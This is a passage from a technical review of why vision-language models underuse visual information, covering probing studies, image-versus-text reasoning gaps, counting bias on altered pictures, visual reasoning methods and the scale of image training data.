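| Task | Guessing | Probe on the encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
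|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same spot in a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same part of an object | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Part with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Nearer object | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Painting style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Odd one out | 32.5% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

In the first task, comparing patch vectors found the right point 81.9% of the time. The full model scored 17.0%, which is worse than its score with a blank image. In the depth task, the full model scored only 5.6 points higher than it did with a blank image. Its blank-image score was above 50%, probably because the question names the two objects, and some kinds of object are usually nearer the camera.

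The other encoders gave similar results. The probe beat the full model in all 24 combinations of task and encoder, and in nine of them the full model did worse with the pictures than without them. The models also chose each answer letter about as often with the pictures as without them, which suggests that the pictures made little difference.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. On four of the tasks, they probed the visual vectors after the projector and after each layer of the backbone. The scores mostly held steady, although in a few cases they fell sharply at the last layer. The wording of the prompt was not the main problem either, since adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and tuning them on 1,000 examples brought only small gains.

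Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the backbone separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million parameters each time. Tuning the backbone gave the largest improvement on most tasks. It also reduced the skew in the model's answer letters. In the first task, the distance between the model's mix of letters and the correct mix (0 if identical, 1 if they don't overlap) fell from 0.494 to 0.121. After tuning the encoder, it was 0.500.

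The comparison between probe and model somewhat favored the probe. The researchers gave the probe the exact positions of the marked points, while the full model had to find them and read the letters beside them in two pictures joined into one. The depth probe was also a network trained on a separate set of depth images. These advantages must account for some of the gap, but they do not affect the fine-tuning result, because the backbone improved on the same kind of joined picture.

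The models were also small and are now old. The same drop appeared in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had adapted the encoder to work with the backbone, but these models date from 2023 and 2024.

### Probing newer models

Outsiders cannot probe GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because the companies do not release the models' vectors. The newer probing studies therefore use fairly small open models.

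*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. A probe measured, layer by layer, whether the visual tokens covering an object pointed more strongly to the right word ("yellow") than to the alternatives ("red", "blue"). These models receive the picture before the question, so the visual tokens cannot contain hints from the question. The probe found both the object and the right attribute in 84.4% of the questions LLaVA got wrong and 70.0% of those Qwen got wrong.

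Because a probe can be wrong, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They covered the object with visual noise and ran the probe again:

share of errors with the information present ≥ 1 − P(probe finds nothing) / P(probe finds nothing after noise)

The probe found nothing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors before noise was added and in about 69% afterward. The bound for LLaVA is therefore 1 − 0.156/0.693, or 77.5%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

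The bound assumes that the probe fails at least as often when the information is missing as when noise weakens it. That may be false. If the vectors show a banana but hold nothing about its colour, a probe could still guess "yellow". Noise would hide the banana too, making that guess harder.

*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for the slant of textured surfaces. Simple probes on the visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-3B recovered two measures of slant with R² values of 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Yet the models in the study judged slant poorly until the researchers trained them on the task.

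### Why the backbone might turn to the picture late

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, suggest that the backbone underuses pictures because text tokens enter it less processed than visual tokens. They studied PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model whose backbone has 18 layers. The starting vector of a word such as "car" was closest to those of other spellings of the word, followed by meaningless fragments. The visual tokens had already been through the encoder, and those with similar vectors showed similar things. The researchers argue that the early layers therefore work mainly on the text, and that the model retrieves what it needs from the picture in layers near the end.

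Their main evidence comes from activation patching, which means copying vectors from one point in a model to another and measuring how the output changes. They copied vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured the change in the model's probabilities for the next token:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the original probability of token i and qᵢ is its probability after patching, so D is 0 if nothing changes. Patching the text vectors gave an average D of 34.23, and patching the visual vectors gave 0.20. The last layers needed heavily processed text vectors, but visual vectors that had barely changed since layer 4 were enough.

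In another test, the researchers replaced eight visual vectors in each image with the vectors of similar words from its caption. Attention to those positions rose, which they take as a sign that text needs more processing.

Both results have other possible explanations. Patching visual vectors at layer 15 would also have little effect if the backbone had already extracted the relevant information from them. Attention may have risen because a backbone trained first on text responds more strongly to anything that looks like text.

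Each layer's attention consists of several parallel units called heads. In a further test, the researchers switched off the 20 heads that attended most to the image. The share of captions that another AI model judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, but the share of questions answered correctly stayed at 68%, and it rose to 72% when only five or ten heads were off. The tests used only 100 to 200 images, so the four-point rise may be chance, but the result does not suggest that the answers depended much on those heads.

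Other models did not follow the pattern closely. In Qwen2-VL-2B, text tokens attended more to each visual token, on average, than to each other. In PaliGemma2-10B, visual vectors changed a lot in the early layers. *Reading Images Like Texts* also found that models recognise an object's attributes in earlier layers and identify the object in later ones. Late retrieval is therefore a plausible account of one small model. Shanbhag and colleagues did not retrain a model to test whether earlier retrieval would improve its answers.

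There is better evidence that the language backbone determines how a model retrieves visual information. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identified a small set of attention heads that locate the part of an image a question refers to and pass its content to the output. Heads found in one model were also essential in another with the same backbone but a different encoder. This fits the finding that tuning the backbone helped most.

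### Seeing, knowing and connecting the two

Some questions about pictures require a fact that the picture doesn't show, such as where a photographed moth is native. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted the errors of four open models on such questions. They used the blind baseline as a filter, dropping any question that one of the models answered correctly with a white canvas in place of the picture, which left 6,979 questions.

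For each question, the researchers checked whether the model recognised the thing in the picture. It had to answer yes to "Is this a pale tussock moth?" and no when the question was repeated with each of three wrong names. If it recognised the moth but gave the wrong region, they asked for the region again with the moth's name in the question. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Result | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
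|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the thing | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, wrong even when given the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |
| Recognised it, right only when given the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised it and answered correctly | up to 21% | up to 35% |

Only the third row fits the claim about unused information, since the model recognised the moth and had learned the fact but did not combine the two. The researchers cite two earlier studies that trace this to timing. The backbone identifies what the picture shows in its later layers, after the layers that recall facts. In one of those studies, having the model name the subject of the picture before answering improved its answers.

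However, the largest group of errors came from missing knowledge, which better use of the picture would not fix. Some errors in the third row may also come from weak recognition, because confirming a name given in the question is easier than producing it. The researchers warn that their categories describe how a model behaves on the tests and do not establish causes. Their probes barely distinguished the second row from the third, scoring 53.5 against 49.8 for random guessing.

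### Misprints and five-legged dogs

A model's reliance on habit is easiest to detect when the picture contradicts what the model expects. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues altered words in 1,706 documents and had models transcribe pages from them. In one version they scrambled the inner letters of words, so "standard" became "sdanartd". In another they replaced the words with random letters, such as "xkpmewqi".

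When Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, transcribed scientific papers, its word-level accuracy fell by 1.9 points if the text contained random letters and by 6.5 points if it contained scrambled words. The letters were equally legible in both versions, so the larger drop must come from the scrambled words' resemblance to real ones. When the model got a scrambled word wrong, it wrote the original word 69% of the time. When the researchers swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsnbard"), accuracy fell by 12.4 points and the model wrote the original word in 80% of its errors. Tesseract, a conventional transcription program that works character by character, lost less than one point in every version.

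This habit led GPT-6 Astra to read "cirto" as "grito". The prompt told the models not to add anything to the document but did not mention misprints, so some corrections may be a reasonable response to an unclear request. The small Qwen3-VL-4B also lost 9.9 points on random letters, where no familiar word could mislead it, so its errors came partly from failing to read the letters.

Counting questions leave less doubt about what the user wants. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered pictures of familiar things, such as animals with an extra leg and an Adidas logo with an extra stripe. The models made no mistakes on a check with unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17% accuracy on counting questions, and about three quarters of their answers gave the count for the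 usual version. They were right about five-legged mammals 2.5% of the time.

Newer models do better, but the problem persists. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, while the models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, while the open model Gemma 4 31B got 64.6%.

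In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual count. If the models were just bad at counting, their wrong answers would have varied more. Changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the animal in the picture and given its usual count.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to weaken the habit. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images were altered. Turning on reasoning, which was off in the main test, added 3.8 points for the four open models they tried it on. All of these gains were small compared with the 42-point drop.

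These results reveal a weakness in the blind baseline, which can show that a model relies on a picture but not what it uses the picture for. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the usual count for 76% of altered pictures but for only 17% of the same questions without a picture. Replacing the picture with a grey one changed 95% of its answers. The model was relying heavily on the picture, but mainly to recognise the animal, which then led it to give the usual count.

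### Whether the model could have used the information

A successful probe shows that a suitable program can get the answer from the vectors, but there are three reasons to doubt that the backbone could do the same. First, researchers usually give the probe the relevant locations, as Fu and colleagues did with the marked points and Veikherman and colleagues did with boxes around objects. Second, the probe may rely on features that only correlate with the answer, a possibility that *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) lists among the limits of its own analysis of ten models. Third, the backbone may never have learned the operation that the probe performs, such as comparing patches from two different pictures.

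In *Hidden in plain sight*, the backbone could do much more with the same kind of input after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, so it could learn to use the visual information. But this also suggests that it lacked the skill beforehand, in which case "ignored" is an inaccurate description of how it treated the picture.

Better evidence comes from changes that help without retraining. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the backbone's attention to the object in question, they corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probe had found the information and 12% of the other errors. The probe therefore detects something the model can use. However, about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained despite the increased attention.

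Without using probes, Ding and colleagues had the model draw a box around every leg and, separately, say how many legs there were. Among pairs of original and altered pictures for which Qwen3-VL-8B drew different numbers of boxes, its stated count differed in only 10.9%. When they put the model's own boxes into the prompt before the question, the share rose to 60.9%. With more visual tokens per picture, adding the boxes raised its accuracy on altered pictures from 8.1% to 29.8%. For the additional pictures it got right, the model could have used the leg locations it had already found.

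But the boxes were often wrong. At the lower image resolution, 69% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on the altered pictures were wrong and came with the wrong number of boxes, while 26.5% were wrong although the boxes were right. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 89% and 3.6%, and putting its boxes in the prompt did not improve its accuracy. Learned patterns may cause some of the wrong boxes, since a model might stop after drawing four boxes if the subject usually has four legs.

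By this measure, unused information accounts for about 28% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors, far below the 70% that probing gave for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two figures do not contradict each other, since the models and tasks differ and counting legs is probably harder than naming a colour. The 70% is best read as the share of errors that a better backbone might fix, and the 28% as the share in which the model had demonstrably found the answer but gave a different one.

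## Reasoning less well from pictures than from words

A model may get everything it needs from an image and still reason less well than it would from text. This is easiest to check with printed problems, because the model can transcribe them. If it solves its own transcript as well as the original text, it can read the image, and any drop in performance on the image must arise when it reasons from the image directly.

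### Splitting the gap in two

Lau and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on typed problems, on images of the same problems, and on the transcripts that the model made of those images. The gap then divides into two parts:

A(text) − A(image) = [A(text) − A(transcript)] + [A(transcript) − A(image)]

The first bracket is the cost of reading, and the second is the cost of reasoning from the image.

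One study gave four models 500 competition mathematics problems and told them to reason step by step. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, scored 50.87% from text, 52.93% from its own transcripts of the images and 39.93% from the images themselves. It scored 2.06 points higher from its transcripts than from the original text, so misreading the images did not explain its lower score on them. The 13-point drop from transcripts to images came from reasoning less well. The other three models followed the same pattern.

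| Model | Text | Transcript | Image | Reading cost | Reasoning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% | −0.9 | 5.5 |

In one of the problems, Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 but can't remember how, and the question is what number he should multiply 10 by. When the problem was given as text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 3/2. When it was given as an image, the model read the numbers correctly and worked out that 10 × 3/2 is 15, but then gave 15 as the answer instead of the number to multiply by.

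The split may understate how much accuracy is lost to misreading the image. The model transcribes the image in a separate request, where reading is the whole task, and it may read less carefully when it also has to solve the problem. The split counts any extra misreadings as reasoning errors. When Lau and colleagues asked the models to describe the image in detail before solving the problem in the same answer, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose to 52.1%, slightly above its text score, but the other three models' scores changed by less than half a point.

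All four models also scored 1.9 to 7.6 points lower when given the typed problem with its image than when given the typed problem alone. The prompt introduced the typed problem as a description of the image, and that odd wording may explain some of the drop.

### Wrong answers after correct transcripts

Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers came on problems it had transcribed correctly. The counts for the 500 images were:

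| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 351 | 133 |
| Faulty transcript | 5 | 11 |

Of the model's 144 wrong answers, 133 (92%) followed a correct transcript of the problem. This is not strong evidence that misreading is not the problem, because the model transcribed 484 of all 500 problems correctly (96.8%). If misreading had no effect on the answers, about 96.8% of the wrong ones would follow a correct transcript. The model did much worse on the problems it misread, getting 11 of 16 wrong (69%), compared with 27% of the others.

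The images also account for only about 22 of the 144 errors, because the model misses about a quarter of the 500 problems, or roughly 122, even when it gets them as text. At that rate, it would have missed about four of the 16 misread problems instead of 11, so misreading could explain up to seven of the 22 extra errors. The true number may be lower, because problems that are hard to transcribe may also be hard to solve. The transcript scores are better evidence because they measure the loss from misreading directly. Qwen3-VL-8B did no worse on its own transcripts, including the faulty ones, than on the original text.

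### Answers without working

Sun and colleagues, whose March 2026 study includes the problem about Marissa's hike, tested seven models on seven benchmarks. They presented questions in five ways: as text, as an image, as an image with typed instructions, as an image that the model had to transcribe before solving, and as the model's own transcript in a new request. For six of the models, they also added "Please think step-by-step" to the images of the school word problems.

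| Model | Text | Image | Own transcript | Image with "think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% | 87.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% | 70.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 55.1% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% | not tested |

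Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 617 characters per answer when given the text and 32 when given the image. Sun and colleagues conclude that the gap arises mainly because models skip the working when the question is an image. The added sentence supports this for Qwen3-VL-8B. It gave no information about the problems but raised the score by 56 points, so the model could already read and solve most of them. Three of the seven models, including GPT-5.2, had no gap on these problems, so only some models have this problem of skipping the working.

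The instructions may have encouraged the habit by telling the models to enclose "only the final answer" in a pair of tags, which a model could take as a ban on writing anything else. Pixtral-12B scored 3.8% even on the typed problems, which suggests that it took the instructions that way. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the instructions were part of the image and 4.5% when they were typed beside it.

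The transcript scores in this study are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the problems from images, so it can evidently read them. Yet by the formula above, reading lowered its score by about 28 points and reasoning from the image raised it by about 28. Pixtral-12B did far better on its transcripts than on the text they copied. The transcripts probably differed from the typed questions in some way that affected the scores, such as the wording of the instructions.

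Sun and colleagues also sorted 5,245 wrong answers by type. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors from images and 11.1% of those from text, as one would expect if models were skipping intermediate steps. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared the same models on the same benchmarks.

### Whether shorter answers are the cause

In a November 2026 paper, Lau and colleagues found that models reasoned less well from images than from text even when their answers were about the same length. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 949 tokens from text and 985 from images, and the other three models wrote 2% to 5% less from images. The researchers conclude that answer length is unlikely to explain the gap.

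Different prompts explain most of the disagreement. Lau and colleagues always asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the models wrote out their working in both formats. Sun and colleagues did not ask for it in their main test, and some models left it out when they had an image. Adding the request recovered 56 of the 63 points that Qwen3-VL-8B had lost. The remaining gap of about seven points is close to the 4.7 points that the same model lost in Lau and colleagues' harder mathematics test. Missing working can therefore explain very large gaps, but a gap of several points remains when a model writes as much working for images as for text.

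Answer length also does not fully explain the losses in Sun and colleagues' own data. InternVL3-8B scored 35 points lower on the word problems when they were given as images, although its answers were slightly longer (142 words against 131). On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, it wrote about 5 words from text and 122 from images, because it often copied out the question first, and still scored 26 points lower from images. The researchers accept that length alone does not measure the quality of reasoning and that their evidence does not fully establish the cause.

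More capable models still lose a few points with step-by-step prompts. Lau and colleagues tested three from 2026:

| Model | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, image | Graduate science, text | Graduate science, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

The gaps were larger on the harder questions. This comparison has no transcript scores, so it does not show how much of the loss came from misreading the images. Graduate science questions contain formulas and unusual names, which are easier to misread than ordinary sentences.

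### Fonts, resolution and real documents

How text looks affects some models' accuracy even when they can read it. Sun and colleagues redrew their questions in white on black, in a typewriter-style font, and in a handwriting font. Changing the style moved accuracy by up to 38 points, although only handwriting lowered it on average. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B got 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong when transcribing the handwriting, and they were no more likely to answer incorrectly when they had transcribed a question badly. This transcription check covered only 50 questions per model and benchmark, so it could have missed the effect of an occasional misread digit.

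Most models kept their accuracy at half resolution but got much worse below that. The steep drop fits the results for DeepSeek-OCR, whose transcription failed quickly once letters became too small.

On questions about research papers, the models instead did better with images. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from the typed text of the papers and 77.3% from images of their pages, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose from 37.7% to 76.1%. Most of this advantage did not depend on the look of real pages. When Sun and colleagues redrew the same text as plain images, GPT-5.2 still scored 70.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B 71.4%. They suggest that models do well on real pages because their training data contain many of them, but that could explain only the rest of the advantage. The typed version seems to have been unusually hard for the models, for reasons that are unclear.

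Five of six models did worse with screenshots of Wikipedia pages than with typed passages, losing between 3.5 and 14 points. The test had only 100 questions. The wording of some screenshots also differed from the typed passages, so changes in the articles may account for part of the loss.

### Training models to reason from images

Training might teach a model to solve problems from images when it can already solve them as text. Sun and colleagues collected Qwen3-VL-8B's own correct solutions to typed word problems, paired each with an image of its problem, and trained the model to write the solution from the image. Training on about 7,000 examples took two hours on one processor. The model's score from images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, close to its text score of 94.1%, and its answers grew from about 4 words to 110.

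These gains came from training only the language backbone. Training only the vision encoder raised the score to 85.3%. But that doesn't prove the encoder was at fault, since changing its vectors might also lead the backbone to write out its reasoning.

The gap between text and image scores can shrink mostly because a model gets worse at text. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU questions instead, its gap on that test shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5. Its text score fell from 78.4% to 72.2%, while its image score rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%. The training also made no significant difference on MMMU-Pro, a test with diagrams and other real pictures, in the version that puts the whole question into an image.

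Lau and colleagues' method, TIGER, uses reinforcement learning. They gave each model about 45,000 mathematics problems as text and as images, and kept the ones it solved from text but missed from images, which left between 1,586 and 4,043 per model. They then trained the model on those images, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right format. As a control, they trained a second copy on the same problems as text. The table shows the scores on the 500 test images.

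| Model | Before training | After training on text | After training on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | 58.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.9% | 79.3% | 82.4% |

For the three weaker models, most of the improvement required training on images. For Qwen3-VL-8B, training on text produced 8.4 points of the 11.5-point gain, so most of the gain came from getting better at mathematics. After training, all four models scored higher on images than they originally had on text. This does not prove that the gap closed, because training on images may have raised their text scores too.

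The gains carried over to some real pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 54.5% to 65.8% on MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams. It gained only 0.9 points on difficult charts and 1.4 points on a test of spatial relations for robots. Better reasoning seems to help most when the picture is simple and the problem is long.

Lau and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. They ran typed problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and used the differences between the resulting vectors to find directions associated with reasoning. They then measured how much of a vector h, produced from an image, lies along those directions:

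R = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

Here P keeps only the part of h that lies along the reasoning directions, so R is 0 if h has no such part and 1 if h lies entirely along them. Training raised the average R for Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.315 to 0.377 with images and to 0.356 with text. Problems with a higher R were more likely to be answered correctly, but this correlation does not show that a higher R causes better reasoning.

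In a more direct test, inserting the trained model's visual vectors into the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B raised its score from 70.9% to 75.2%, more than a third of the full gain from training. The rest presumably came from changes in how the backbone uses those vectors.

### Whether words can hold what a picture shows

A picture of a word problem loses nothing when a model transcribes it. Most pictures are different, and some researchers argue that reasoning in words is itself what holds models back. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, make this argument from 388 puzzles that test visual skills people develop in early childhood, on which leading models do far worse than adults. Their reasoning has three steps:

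1. Models reason by writing out their intermediate steps in words.
2. Words lose some of what a picture shows, such as the exact outline of a shape or the course of one line among several.
3. Many visual tasks depend on the details that words lose.

In one puzzle given to Gemini 3 Pro, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The model described the cup's line as curving down, running along the bottom and going up to the green bin, but that line leads to the blue one. The model had switched lines at a crossing. In another puzzle, it had to find the piece that fits a hole. It described the candidates as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck", where a person would compare the outlines, and it chose the wrong piece.

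Andrew Dai, the head of Elorian, makes a similar case. Dai spent 14 years at Google Brain and DeepMind and led data work on Gemini, according to Fast Company Middle East. His examples in the newsletter The Neuron are a map of the London metro and a tangled USB cord, which are easy to take in by eye but almost impossible to explain fully in text. He thinks models may need a visual scratchpad, much as people picture a sofa in their living room before buying it. He also gives the example of counting. People can count three balls at a glance, but to count twenty they have to keep track of which ones they have counted, which children do by pointing. Dai told Lorica in *Reasoning Doesn't Start With Language* (2026) that leading models cannot accurately count 13 people in a room. Elorian sells models for visual reasoning, so Dai has a commercial interest in the argument.

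There are good reasons to doubt the strong form of this claim. The visual tokens stay in the model's input while it writes, so the backbone can use them at every step, and the words don't have to contain all the information. Words can also describe more than the examples suggest. For most purposes, a metro map is equivalent to a list of stations and connections. A tangled cord could be described as a list of 200 points along its length, which would take roughly a thousand tokens, a small number for a reasoning model. The difficult part is perceiving the image accurately enough to produce the list.

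The written working in Chen and colleagues' examples doesn't show whether a model misperceived the crossing or saw it correctly and lost the detail in words either, because both errors would produce the same wrong description. In their results, the version of Qwen3-VL-235B that writes out long reasoning scored 22.2% on the puzzles, and the version that doesn't scored 19.5%. Writing more should not have helped if putting a picture into words did serious damage.

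Some models do better when they can enlarge parts of a picture, mark them with boxes or analyse them with code before they answer. The boxes that helped Qwen3-VL-8B count legs were coordinates written as text. The programs that helped Claude Fable 5 on ActiveVision mostly measured shapes, and measurements are also easy to put into words. These gains therefore suggest that the models lacked accurate measurements more than a way to think in pictures. But following a path, the task that best fits Chen and colleagues' argument, stayed difficult even with code.

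Letting models draw their answers has not solved the problem so far. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of their puzzles so that image generators could answer by marking the picture, for instance by tracing a route through a maze. The best of the three generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the mazes. Image generators are built for a different purpose from reasoning models, so these results are weak evidence of what a reasoning model could do if it learned to draw.

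Some researchers are training models to reason in images from the start. Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optical Reasoning*, propose using images alone as the medium of reasoning. Wen (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, found that existing image and video generators could not reason about text on their canvas unless a separate text component supplied the answer. Wen then trained image-only models from scratch, which read a question from one picture and wrote their steps in others. They did much better when they spread the steps over several frames than when they answered in one. Step-by-step reasoning therefore does not depend on text tokens. But because the steps were still writing, the result does not show that pictures work better than words for visual problems.

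In October 2026, Elorian released its first model, Glimpse, which was designed to use images as part of its reasoning. *Elorian’s first AI model wants to reason with images* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Glimpse beat GPT-6 Astra on scientific charts and on captions for short videos in Elorian's own tests. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning with images.

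Generating pictures at every step is also slow, which is a particular problem for models that follow video as it happens. Zhu, Deng and colleagues at Apple work on such models, and in *Beyond Visual CoT* they investigate whether a model can learn to think visually without producing the images. *Mull-Tokens* (2026) describes a related approach in which the model reasons through extra hidden tokens that are neither words nor pictures. If such methods work well, they will avoid the delay of generating pictures, but people will no longer be able to inspect the model's intermediate steps to see where it went wrong.

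## The shortage of training data for seeing

Better ways of reasoning from pictures won't help with skills that a model never learned, and the last of the five explanations is that developers have too little material to teach them. A "shortage of visual data" can mean at least four different things:

1. Developers have too few images with accompanying text.
2. They have enough images, but the text leaves out position, number and fine detail.
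3. They have few recordings of people operating software.
4. Pictures teach a model less than the same amount of text, because text records human thinking and pictures record only the world.

More captioned photographs would fix a shortage of images, but they would do little to improve a model's counting if the captions seldom give the number of objects shown.

### How much data there is

Amounts of text and images are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. Kimi K2 was trained on 15 trillion text tokens. SigLIP 2 was trained on 40 billion pairs of images and text, including many repeats because the pairs came from about 10 billion images. Most of the text in such pairs is short. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) gives an average caption length of 13.5 tokens for COCO and 15.8 for Flickr30k, two widely used collections of photographs. It also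 describes two collections with much longer captions written by AI models. The table uses these lengths to estimate how much text each collection holds.

| Data | Images | Text tokens per image | Text tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2's text pretraining | none | – | 15 trillion |
| SigLIP 2's image-text collection | about 10 billion | about 15 (assumed) | about 150 billion |
| DreamLIP's long captions | 30 million | about 170 (assumed) | about 5 billion |
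| ShareGPT4V's long captions | 1.2 million | 169 | about 200 million |

By this estimate, SigLIP 2's image captions contain roughly a hundredth as much text as Kimi K2's training data. But at 256 visual tokens per image, the images would come to about 2.6 trillion tokens, or about a sixth of Kimi K2's total. Detailed descriptions of images are therefore scarce, even though images are fairly plentiful.

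Even plentiful images could be too few if models need more of them than of text. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, argue that they do. A developer with a fixed amount of compute C can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. The best number of tokens D and the best number of parameters N both grow as powers of C:

D ∝ C^b and N ∝ C^(1−b)

Researchers at Meta and New York University estimated b at 0.53 for text and 0.63 for images. The ideal ratio of image data to text therefore rises as models grow, roughly in proportion to N^0.57. If a model with 1 billion parameters needed equal amounts, one with 100 billion would need 14 times as much image data as text, and one with a trillion 51 times as much.

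Those figures come from models learning to generate images rather than answer questions about them. For models that only write text, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates b at about 0.35 for ordinary text and between 0.31 and 0.38 for text that accompanied images. As models get larger, the data needed to understand images may therefore grow no faster than the data needed for text.

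### Adding more image data to the same text

In their July 2026 study, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent also directly measured the effect of extra image data. They trained models of six sizes from scratch on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of image-text data from the web, which included captioned pictures and documents with pictures among the paragraphs. Instead of a vision encoder, the models had a single layer that turned image patches into visual tokens, and the training loss was computed only on the text tokens.

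The researchers then tested the models without fine-tuning, usually showing them one to three solved examples before each question. The table gives the results for the largest model, which uses 3 billion parameters on each token.

| Test | 25 billion image-text tokens | 50 billion | 75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 image tests | 33.1% | 35.1% | 37.5% |
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | 13.9% | 28.0% | 39.7% |
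| Counting, easier pictures (CountBench) | 16.7% | 28.3% | 34.1% |
| Counting, harder pictures (CountQA) | 3.8% | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Five tests of spatial reasoning | 38.4% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| 16 tests in text only | 45.5% | 45.2% | 46.0% |

Tripling the image-text data nearly tripled the score for reading text in photographs and doubled both counting scores, but the spatial scores barely changed. It did not lower the text scores, which averaged 44.8% for the model trained without images.

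The models with more image data also trained for longer, which could explain some of the improvement. But a larger share of images helped even when the total amount of data was the same. When each of the three models had seen 275 billion tokens of all kinds, they averaged 33.1%, 34.1% and 35.3% on the image tests.

A model's ability to read text in photographs seems to depend almost entirely on how much image data it was trained on. The model with the most images scored 30.3% on TextVQA partway through training, after about 52 billion image-text tokens. Another model scored 28.0% at the end of its training, after 50 billion image-text tokens and about 77 billion more tokens of ordinary text than the first model had been trained on at that point.

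At this small scale, the results for reading and simple counting support the claim that models have too little image data. Kimi K2.5's developers used roughly 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, so another 50 billion may not matter for their model. The flat spatial scores are harder to interpret. The captions may contain too little information about position, or the model tested may be too weak to use what they do contain. It scored about 32% on SEAM, one of the five spatial tests, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

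A larger share of images is not always better. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) reports on 300 models trained with different amounts and proportions of image data. Models with 1 billion parameters did best across text and image tests when 10% to 20% of the tokens in the last part of pretraining were visual. Models with 79 million parameters did better with a larger share. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, image-text data made up 9% to 23% of all tokens, so both studies support a modest proportion at these sizes.

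### What captions leave out

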